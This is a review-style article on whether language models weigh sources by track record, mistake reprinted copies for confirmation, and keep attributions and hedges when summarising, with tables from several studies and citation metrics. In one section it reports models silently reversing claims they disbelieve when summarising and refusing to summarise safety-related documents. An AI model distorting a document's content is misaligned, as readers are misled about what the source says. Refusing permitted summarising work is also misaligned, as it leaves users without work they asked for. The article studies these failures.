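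The two studies do agree about popularity. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness. Popularity would be a poor guide to vendor claims, because a famous software company has as much reason to exaggerate as an obscure one.

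### From "you learned" to "someone said"

None of these tests isolates the effect of attribution. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) comes closest, because it keeps a piece of information fixed and changes only how the model receives it. The model reads a short description of a scene and estimates the probability of a statement about it. It then reads one more sentence, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and gives a new estimate. In Jhang's example of this kind of reasoning, a wet street and people carrying umbrellas suggest rain, until one hears of a water-splashing festival nearby.

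Jhang ran this test on 15 configurations (models with particular settings), using 120 or 240 scenes for each. Every scene had one extra sentence that made the statement more likely and another that made it less likely. With the "learned" wording, estimates moved an average of 16 to 29 points in the expected direction, depending on the configuration. With the "someone said" wording, they moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15. The exceptions were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose 0.9-point reduction was too small to establish, and Qwen3.5-4B, whose estimates moved slightly more.

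| Configuration | Movement when "learned" (points) | Reduction when "someone said" (points) | Reduction as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 5% |

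Part of the reduction comes from estimates that moved the wrong way. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates, for example, did so 7.9% of the time with the "learned" wording and 12.5% of the time with "someone said". This is odd if the model is only trusting the claim less, because doubt should make an estimate move less without reversing its direction. GPT-6.1 Sol also discounted unevenly, with most of its reduction coming from sentences that should have lowered the estimate.

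Is a discount of 14% or 21% too small? The study can't say, because its dataset records only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability. Nobody collected human estimates of how far it should move. The wording leaves the matter open too, since the right discount depends on who "someone" is. Let H be the statement, U the extra sentence, and r the probability that U is true given that this person said it. If the remark matters only through what it suggests about U, then:

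$$P(H \mid \text{someone said } U) = r \cdot P(H \mid U) + (1-r) \cdot P(H \mid \text{not } U)$$

If learning that U is false would leave the estimate roughly unchanged, the remark should move the estimate r times as far as learning that U is true would. On that assumption, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate implies that the anonymous speaker is right about four times in five. This seems reasonable for a stranger's remark about the weather but high for gossip. For claim 2, r would be the probability that the subsidy will end, given that an unnamed official said so. That probability would depend on the official's position and motives, and the article gives little information about either.

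The Turkish experiment by Karakaş and Şimşek tests for a similar discount in grammar. When the prompt explicitly asked for a past tense, Gemma 3 27B used the direct-evidence ending *-DI* 97.9% of the time after a trustworthy source and still 84.5% of the time after an untrustworthy one, counting only answers with one of the two past-tense endings. The drop was nearly as large as people's on the same measure (67.7% to 51.8%), although the model completed a larger set of sentences.

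Other researchers vary expressions of belief. Jhang describes a 2026 study by Du and colleagues that sorts these expressions into 17 types, including evidential ones, and examines whether models follow the text or their own prior beliefs. An earlier study by Belém and colleagues asked models to judge from a speaker's wording how probable the speaker thought something was. It attributed every statement to a speaker, so it could not show how attribution affected the models' answers.

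### Copies that look like confirmation

A claim also deserves more weight when more independent sources support it. Suppose Talvio puts its 30% figure in a press release and three trade magazines reprint it. Someone searching for evidence would find three articles, but all three would repeat a single claim from the vendor.

Copying of this sort is common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a duplicate detector on 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. It linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Of 150 linked pairs they checked, 52 shared a news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated pieces, 8 were press releases and 27 were false alarms. The true share is probably higher than 18.9%, because the sample left out most of the collection it came from and the detector missed reworded copies.

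The researchers then tested whether four models mistake copies for confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and showed each model either one report of a claim or several. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims as true:

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
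|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Because the people were invented, the models could not know which claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The table therefore measures how persuasive the reports were. Two extra copies of a report greatly increased acceptance by Meta's Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's phi4. The increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost anything in a single report.

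The note explained that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. It had almost no effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4, but too much on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With one report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 64% of the claims. Three reprints carry about as much evidence as the original report, so it should have accepted about the same share. Instead it accepted none, rejecting even the true claims. It seems to have treated the note as a warning against the story. In a newsroom tool, accurately labeling wire copy could therefore make the model reject accurate news.

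The forced choice between true and false doesn't explain these results. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, phi4 chose it for 68% of the claims with one report, but it accepted 96% of the claims when the report appeared three times.

Repetition also reversed the models' ranking of sources in *Whose Facts Win?*. When two social media users each posted the same table, all 13 models preferred it to the conflicting table from a government agency. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the second user. When Schuster and colleagues tested the two effects separately, showing the same user's table twice shifted the preference by 30.0 points on average, almost as much as adding a second user with an identical table (33.9 points). Naming both users above a single table shifted it by only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the agency's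 table.

Newer models did better when the prompt explained where each report came from. In the scenarios by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 counted evidence much as a careful reader would. Its choices changed by 2.7 points when a report was repeated, by 1.3 when a second speaker passed on the same report, and by 75.0 when the second speaker had a separate original record. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 42.3 points when the second speaker had a separate record. But plain repetition still changed the choices of some strong models, by 17 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 23 points in the opposite direction for GPT-6 Sol.

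These scenarios state which original record each message passes on, whereas the repeated tables in *Whose Facts Win?* came with no such explanation. That probably explains much of the difference in results, but the models here were also more recent. No study varies the models' age and the information about origins separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Llama 3.2 and phi4 failed to use an explicit note, which suggests that the information alone is not enough.

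### Getting models to use what they recognise

Some models that ignore a source's track record can be prompted to use it. Zhang and colleagues ran all 500 scenarios on three Qwen models, adding different text just before the final question in each version. One version restated the facts about each source in prose, including its track record and the quality of its evidence. Two others gave the same facts in a structured record, one with a general rule for weighing evidence and one without. A control version added irrelevant text about as long as the structured record.

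| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The numbers are swap effects in points. For the two larger models, restating the facts helped and the rule helped much more, while the structured format made no clear difference to this measure. The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events, and not to treat repeated reports as independent confirmation. Since the swap effect measures something the rule explicitly requires, the gain shows that these models can weigh track records when asked, but not that they would do so unprompted.

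The smallest model's swap effect never rose above 0.6, although the same rule made it respond more to whether reports had separate origins. So an instruction that works for one model or one feature of a source may fail for another. All three models always answered correctly when a trusted record settled the question, whichever addition was used, so the rule did not make them worse at using conclusive evidence.

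Asking models to rate a source first can also help. When models had to rate a news site's reliability before revising their answer, the correlation between their revisions and their own ratings was 0.46. The correlation with published ratings was only 0.09, up from 0.03 when models were not asked to rate the site. Ashkinaze and colleagues think models fail in two separate ways, by misjudging which sites are reliable and by only partly acting on their own judgements. Telling models instead to weight new evidence in proportion to its source's reliability also made them more sensitive to reliability, but it made them revise too much and give up correct answers more often.

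A prompt was usually not enough to undo the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but in most cases repeated social media tables still disturbed the original ranking. They therefore fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. The training minimised this loss:

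$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_U)\big) + 0.8\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_R)\big)$$

The teacher f_t is the original model, and the student f_s is the copy being trained. C_U is a prompt without repetition, and C_R is the same prompt with one table repeated. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary prompts, and the second penalises changes in its answers when a table appears twice.

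Together with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed table against one from a government agency by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model also kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The improvement carried over to government agencies and social media users, although the training used only newspapers and individuals. But only one small model was tested, and some of the improvement came from the prompt. The method also doesn't correct the original model's ranking of sources. If that model trusted vendors too much, the trained model would learn to trust them just as much, and more consistently.

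Another option is to remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and showed the models only one report from each group of copies. This cut phi4's acceptance of false claims spread by copying from 57% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of the false claims fell about as much, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too. The results somewhat overstate the benefit for copied claims, since the researchers used the same detector to find the copied articles for the experiment and to filter them out.

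Reworded copies need a different detector. Metales and colleagues added a check for whether a report contains names, numbers or quotations that are missing from an earlier one. The check reduced phi4's acceptance of false claims spread by machine-written rewrites from 67% to 14%. But in a separate test, it flagged only 17% of articles that journalists wrote from the same source. So a trade reporter who reworked Talvio's press release and added a few details of her own would usually count as a second source.

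### From separate sources to one article

Most of these tests make the model choose between conflicting sources, such as two observers who disagree about a binder or two tables that give different birth dates. In the example article, nothing contradicts Talvio's 30%. To discount that figure, a model has to notice from the description alone that the source has something to gain, and then lower its estimate without another figure to choose. The "someone said" experiment is closer to this case because it tests one piece of information at a time, but its speaker is unidentified and so has no apparent interest in being believed. None of the studies varies whether a source stands to gain from being believed.

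The results do not show that newer models consistently make better use of track records. GPT-6 Sol used them every time, but Qwen3.8-27B ignored them, while the slightly older Qwen3.6-27B used them a little. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that newer models were no more sensitive to reliability than older ones, though the newest model they tested, GPT-5, is older than GPT-6 Sol. The task also matters, because a model that always follows the better record in a forced choice might still reduce an open estimate by too little.

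A simple, direct test could keep the article and the 30% figure fixed and change only the source, from "Talvio, which sells scheduling software" to "a university team with no ties to the industry". The model would read each version in a separate conversation and estimate how much buying the software would reduce a restaurant's staff turnover. If the estimates were the same on average, the model would have given the seller's interest no weight, even if it could describe that interest well when asked.

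## Do the grades survive when a model summarises or answers?

Models often lose or change a claim's grade when they summarise or answer, but no study seems to have measured how often this happens with a document like the example article. The closest evidence comes from summaries of medical research, chatbots' answers to news questions, and tests with documents that contradict what models learned in training. The newest model in the main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dates from February 2026, and most of the others are much older.

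### Four errors

Each line below rewrites one claim from the example article and gets its grade wrong in a different way.

| Error | Rewritten line |
|---|---|
| Attribution dropped (claim 3) | Talvio's product cuts staff turnover by 30%. |
| Grade inflated (claim 2) | Ministry officials have confirmed that a hiring subsidy will end in January. |
| Grade deflated (claim 1) | The national statistics office claims that unemployment among under-25s rose to 11.4%. |
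| Wrong source (claim 4) | About 40% of restaurants use such software, according to the national statistics office. |

These errors overlap, because dropping an attribution usually inflates the grade too, as the writer then seems to vouch for the claim. The harm depends on whether the attribution supported the claim or gave readers reason to doubt it. Without "the national statistics office said", claim 1 is harder to check but still deserves belief, whereas dropping "Talvio says" from claim 3 presents a sales pitch as fact. Naming the wrong source can inflate the grade, as when the 40% is credited to the statistics office, or deflate it, as when the unemployment rate is credited to Talvio.

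The rewritten claim 2 probably contains the hardest error to spot, because it still attributes the statement to ministry sources. But it turns one official into several, omits the request for anonymity, and changes "said" to "confirmed".

A summary can also inflate a grade by widening the claim. The flat summary in the first section turned a claim about Talvio's product into one about scheduling software in general. Talvio's claim is weak evidence about its own product and almost none about its competitors'. The best-known study of model summaries measured this kind of widening.

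### Broader conclusions in science summaries

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most were summaries of abstracts from a set of 200 in leading medical and general science journals, and the other 600 were of full medical articles.

The researchers coded a text as having a broad conclusion if its statement of the results contained at least one of these:

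- A generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- Any other generalisation in the present tense. "Was associated with" describes the people in the study, while "is associated with" reaches beyond them.
- A recommendation, such as advice that doctors should consider a treatment.

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who did not know where each text came from, recoded 100 of them. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.79 or higher.

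The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. It shows how many more of each model's 100 summaries had one. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
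| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |

The three worst models (Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) added broad conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee single out Claude as the exception, since none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result was close to ChatGPT-4.5's. Its excess was 20 summaries and ChatGPT-4.5's was 21, though only ChatGPT-4.5's was significant at the usual threshold.

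Human experts did much better. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, had published summaries of the same 100 medical articles that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds ratio for containing a broad conclusion was 4.85 for the models' summaries relative to the experts'. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%, which is less than three times as often. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that this is a demanding comparison. Journal Watch writers are specialists writing for specialists, and a university press office might have done worse.

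When the prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely. But DeepSeek's excess also rose from 26 to 48 when the prompt told it only to take a deep breath and work step by step, so the mention of inaccuracy can't fully explain the effect. Longer summaries may also have contributed, because a single broad sentence was enough for a summary to count and the analysis did not adjust for length.

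### How serious were the changes?

The headline figures are largely a count of changes in tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations nearly always are. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense, for every model and prompt.

Some of these changes would mislead a doctor, as the dulaglutide summary might. Others look fairly harmless. DeepSeek wrote that a study "concluded that bariatric surgery is associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers, where the abstract had "was associated". The summary still attributed the claim to one study and kept the comparison with patients who did not have surgery. So the 73% figure includes summaries that probably wouldn't seriously mislead a reader. The gap between models and experts is harder to dismiss, because the same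 rules applied to both.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on 2026 models, so it is unclear whether the result still holds. The closest newer evidence suggests that the tendency persists in models newer than those Peters and Chin-Yee tested. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated scientific conclusions and generics more highly than laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics when asked about scientific reporting, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. Models may therefore overuse generics partly because they overrate the credibility of generics. But a stated preference is only indirect evidence of how a model writes summaries, and ChatGPT-5 dates from 2025.

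### Abstracts that already overstate

A summary can match an abstract and still be more confident than the research behind it. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave gpt-oss-120b about 34,000 full articles from eight journals. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The results cover the roughly 14,000 articles that had a score for all three sections. In six of the journals, the discussion scored lowest. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same.

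Many articles are behind paywalls, so a chatbot may have only the abstract, which has already lost some of the authors' caution. Peters and Chin-Yee's tests on abstracts would miss this loss because they treat the abstract as the standard. In those tests, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already had a broad conclusion, so the models could introduce one when summarising only the other 12.

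Thelwall did not test any summaries, so the overconfidence his title refers to is a prediction. He also used only one model to judge how strong a claim sounds, and did not compare its judgements with those of human readers. He argues that the model's judgement is the one that matters because the model passes the finding on. That is reasonable for gpt-oss-120b, but another model might judge the same sections differently.

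### Chatbots' answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a large study of how chatbots answer questions about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries used the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They asked 30 shared questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added their own. Journalists assessed about 3,000 answers without being told which chatbot had written them. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, of which 45% had at least one significant issue.

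The most common problem was sourcing, with significant issues in 31% of answers. This figure is a poor measure of what happens to evidential grades, because the journalists were judging whether the sources a chatbot provided supported its claims, and an answer with no links also counted as a significant issue. Gemini accounted for 483 of the 848 cases, and 42% of its answers had no direct links. The other three chatbots together had significant sourcing issues in 18% of their answers.

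A chatbot could pass this check and still lose the grade. Suppose it left out "Talvio says", wrote "Talvio's product cuts staff turnover by 30%" and linked to the example article. The article contains the 30% figure, so a journalist might well accept the link as support. Automatic tests of support raise the same problem. An answer that kept "Talvio says" but had no link would fail the check.

A separate category is more relevant. The journalists also judged whether each answer was clear about what was opinion and what was fact, including whether it attributed opinions correctly. They found significant issues in 6% of answers and lesser ones in another 17%. Several of their examples closely resemble the errors in the example article:

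- Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it. This is the same error as dropping "Talvio says".
- Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with a Czech politician, Alexandr Vondra.
- ChatGPT attributed a minister's praise for Ukraine's minerals deal to President Zelensky, although the cited article named the right person.
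- Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of how climate change affects fire risk. The finding came from a researcher at Imperial College London.

Other lost grades are in different categories. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, lists one under inaccurate quotation. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. Leaving that out is like deleting "which sells scheduling software" from claim 3. Under sourcing, the main report describes a Gemini answer about the chipmaker Nvidia that called its graphics cards the "leading choice for gamers". The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle thought that much of the answer's language came from Nvidia's marketing, which would make this a vendor claim presented as fact.

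So the 6% figure misses some lost grades. It is also a share of all answers, including many that had no opinions to misreport, such as answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The rate was probably higher among answers that drew on disputed or interested sources. The category is about opinions, but many weakly supported claims are factual. Talvio's 30% is a factual claim, so one journalist might flag it as an unmarked opinion and another might not. Differences in judgement may help explain why the rate of significant issues in this category ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters.

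The broadcasters also had an interest in the results, since they were judging how chatbots treated their own journalism and used the findings to call for action from AI companies and regulators. Hiding the chatbots' names and checking every significant issue a second time would have reduced bias for or against particular chatbots, but not a tendency among reviewers to judge them all harshly.

These problems may have been shrinking even then. The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, and its rate of significant issues with opinion and fact fell from 12% to 3% between the two rounds. The comparison is rough because the rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers, and the first used some paid versions. No 2026 follow-up seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures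 in July.

### When the model disbelieves the document

The science summaries and news answers show little grade deflation. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did find it when models summarised documents containing claims the models reject.

The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each. Both documents in a pair had the same wording except for the main claim, which they presented as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One version made a claim that models accept, and the other made a conflicting claim. A summary was faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate note of disagreement. The main measure is the *faithfulness gap*:

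$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}(\text{claim the model accepts}) - \text{FaithRate}(\text{claim the model rejects})$$

Here FaithRate is the percentage of summaries that are faithful. A gap of zero means the model's summaries are equally faithful for both kinds of claim. Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of a model, sometimes from different stages of its training). When prompted simply to summarise, every checkpoint had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points.

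Another language model sorted the unfaithful summaries by type. In one type, "confirmed" became "claims" or "alleges", which is grade deflation. In the most serious type, the summary changed the claim itself, stating the opposite of what the document said with no sign of the reversal.

The size of the gap is a poor guide to how misleading a model is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points. But on documents about safety-related topics such as health misinformation and social bias, it refused to summarise 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. A refusal is unhelpful, but it doesn't mislead the reader about the document. One version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a slightly smaller gap overall but reversed 46.9% of these claims.

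All this applies only when the model already has a firm belief. On political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where models had no confident view, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time. Talvio is invented, so a model can't have learnt anything about it and is unlikely to distort claim 3 in this way. Claim 1 is more at risk, because a model trained on an older unemployment rate might treat the 11.4% as wrong. The EBU toolkit describes a similar case in which ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, although he had died in April and the page it cited had the correct information.

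The documents were also unusually authoritative because each presented its claim as the finding of a major study, so the researchers tried seven models on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. With a plain request, the models were unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time. They almost never reversed a claim (2 of 4,592 responses, including those where the model reasoned first), and hedging became the main problem.

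Some of that hedging may have been justified. If an anonymous post states flatly that a herb cures cancer, "the post claims that the herb cures cancer" describes the evidence well, whether or not the model should also correct the post. It is deflation when a model writes "claims" about a published trial because it doubts the result. A scoring scheme that treats every change from "confirmed" to "claims" as an error can't distinguish these cases.

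Models seem to change claims in opposite directions in the science summaries and in these documents, broadening some and weakening others. This may be because models overstate results they rate as plausible and understate those they rate as implausible. No study has tested for both effects on the same documents.

### Where in training the gap appears

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages after it has learnt to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The open model families that Zahraei and colleagues tested included Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers used direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. These developers had also released checkpoints from each stage, so the researchers could see where the gap grew.

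| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning (points) | Gap after preference training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, made little difference. The gap fell to 23.2 points in the smaller Tulu model and stayed at about 31 in the larger one.

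Preference training increased reversals much more than deflation. On the safety-related documents, the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The share with reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that were hedged rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Reversals were already the more common error in this model before preference training, although Zahraei and colleagues describe the change as a shift from visible hedging to invisible reversal.

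The table may also make the effect of preference training look larger than it is, because the second figure includes the gap already produced by supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained their own version of Llama 3.1 8B to measure the two stages separately. Supervised fine-tuning produced a gap of 9.7 points, and preference training added 12.1.

Safety training explains only part of this. When the researchers removed the safety examples from both stages, the final gap shrank from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on the safety-related documents but fell slightly on factual and mathematical ones. The researchers think the models were relying on their own knowledge in those areas.

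They suspect that the preference pairs are partly to blame, because annotators may mark a faithful summary of a harmful or false document as the worse answer. A check of the Tulu 3 reward model, which scores how good an answer is, gives this some support. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics but in only 78.6% on safety topics, where models were least faithful.

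The most convincing evidence came when the researchers rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries of disbelieved documents were the preferred answers, then repeated only the preference training. This cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points, about what supervised fine-tuning had produced on its own. This suggests that the new pairs stopped preference training from widening the gap but did not remove the part that fine-tuning had already caused.

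### Why instructions don't reliably help

A user can't retrain a model but can ask it to be more careful. In these experiments, asking a model to reason first often made the results worse. When Llama 3.1 70B reasoned before summarising, its gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often treated documents as parodies or thought experiments, and it reported only 10.3% of the disbelieved claims faithfully. It treated claims it would normally accept with the same suspicion, and reported only 42.4% of them faithfully.

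Explicitly instructing models to be faithful typically raised faithfulness by several points, and by about 17 points for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, but it made five of 15 models less faithful. Gemma 3 12B had often handled sensitive documents well by reporting the claim and adding a separate disclaimer. The instruction prohibited adding any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", which ruled out disclaimers. Its faithfulness on those documents fell by 26.3 points, so it must have started distorting the claims themselves more often.

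The same instruction would cause trouble with claim 4, because a model can report that claim's grade only by adding a remark of its own. A model told to add nothing would probably repeat the 40% figure without qualification. It might work better to ask the model to keep the words that show who made each claim and to point out disputable figures with no stated source. Neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor Zahraei and colleagues tested an instruction like that.

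## Do citation and faithfulness tests notice a lost grade?

Most citation and faithfulness tests would not reliably detect that an answer had dropped "Talvio says". They are *support tests*, which check whether a cited text backs a statement. A text can back a statement in this sense and still give readers good reason to doubt it. One evaluation from 2026 checks for lost hedges and attributions, but its accuracy figures don't show how well it detects them. No study seems to have run a support test on a document like the example article, so the verdicts below come from applying the tests' published rules to it by hand.

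### How a support test works

Many current tests follow ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. A model receives a question and some passages, and writes an answer with citations. The scoring then has four steps:

1. Split the answer into statements. ALCE usually treats each sentence as one statement.
2. Find the passages that each statement cites. ALCE allows up to three, each 100 words long.
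3. Ask a separate model whether the cited passages, joined together, entail the statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the passages are.
4. Turn these verdicts into citation recall and citation precision.

Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the model judges that the passages P entail the statement s, and 0 if not. For a statement with a set C of cited passages:

$$\text{recall}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C, s) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

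The answer's citation recall is the average over its statements. Citation precision scores each citation instead. A citation c is irrelevant if it does not support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement without it:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A citation scores 1 for precision if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Suppose a model copies claim 1 word for word and cites both the example article and a page of restaurant menus. The statement's recall is 1. The article scores 1 and the menu page scores 0, so precision averages 50%.

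The automatic verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. On one set of everyday questions, the cited passages did not fully support about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, the strongest models tested.

Neither measure assesses how good the passages are as evidence. If three trade magazines reprint Talvio's press release and an answer cites all three, each one supports the 30% figure by itself, so precision is perfect. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant citations because human writers often use them to add credibility, but here the added credibility would be false because all three articles repeat the same press release.

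### Would "the subsidy ends in January" pass?

ALCE's idea of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021), which defines a statement s as *attributable* to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s". For a summary, P is the original article.

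Annotators using this definition judge a summary as a whole and fail it if any part fails. They should fail the flat summary from the first section, because it applies Talvio's 30% to scheduling software in general. But that mistake is unrelated to the missing sources, and a writer could fix it by changing "scheduling software" to "Talvio's product".

After that fix, the verdict depends on what "according to the article" covers. On a loose reading, it covers anything the article reports, so "According to the article, the subsidy ends in January" is acceptable. On a strict reading, it covers only what the article itself states as fact, so the sentence fails because the article only reports that an official said it.

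| Line in the summary | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Youth unemployment rose to 11.4%. | Pass | Fail |
| The hiring subsidy will end in January. | Pass | Fail |
| Talvio's product cuts staff turnover by 30%. | Pass | Fail |
| About 40% of restaurants use such software. | Pass | Pass |
| An unnamed ministry official said the hiring subsidy will end in January. | Pass | Pass |

Neither reading tracks evidential grades. Under the loose reading, the flat and careful subsidy lines get the same mark. The strict reading separates them, but it penalizes dropping the statistics office as heavily as dropping the software company. The only one of the four flat lines it passes is the restaurant figure, which has no stated source.

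ALCE's rules imply the strict reading. Gao and colleagues write that a pass implies the statement "is true based solely on" the cited passages. It is less clear whether their entailment model is that strict about reported speech, and the agreement figures don't cover such sentences separately.

Rashkin and colleagues' guidelines for annotators of summaries have no explicit rule for reported speech. Some of the instructions favour failing a summary that drops the attribution. A summary should fail if it is "misleadingly worded" or "missing important context", and annotators should ask whether the writer of the article would consider it accurate. A reporter who took care to write "a ministry official who asked not to be named said" would probably object to a summary that left those words out. However, annotators must ignore whether the article is correct or trustworthy. That instruction concerns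 the article, not the people it quotes, but an annotator could easily apply it to both.

One worked example in the guidelines nearly answers the question. A summary says that Nikko Jenkins, a convicted murderer, tried to carve "666" into his forehead. The article cites a news site for the information that Jenkins told his attorney about this by phone, and the summary leaves that out. The guidelines mark the summary as fully attributable. But the article's opening also states the incident as fact, without a source, so the example doesn't show what annotators should do when every mention has a source.

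Annotators agreed fairly well on ordinary news summaries, with pairs giving the same verdict 89% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69). They could agree much less on summaries that drop an attribution, since they would have to decide for themselves how to read them.

The guidelines also require every piece of information in a summary to appear in the article. A judge who applies this rule literally could therefore mark down a careful summary for adding that claim 4 has no stated source.

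### What happens when a test splits sentences

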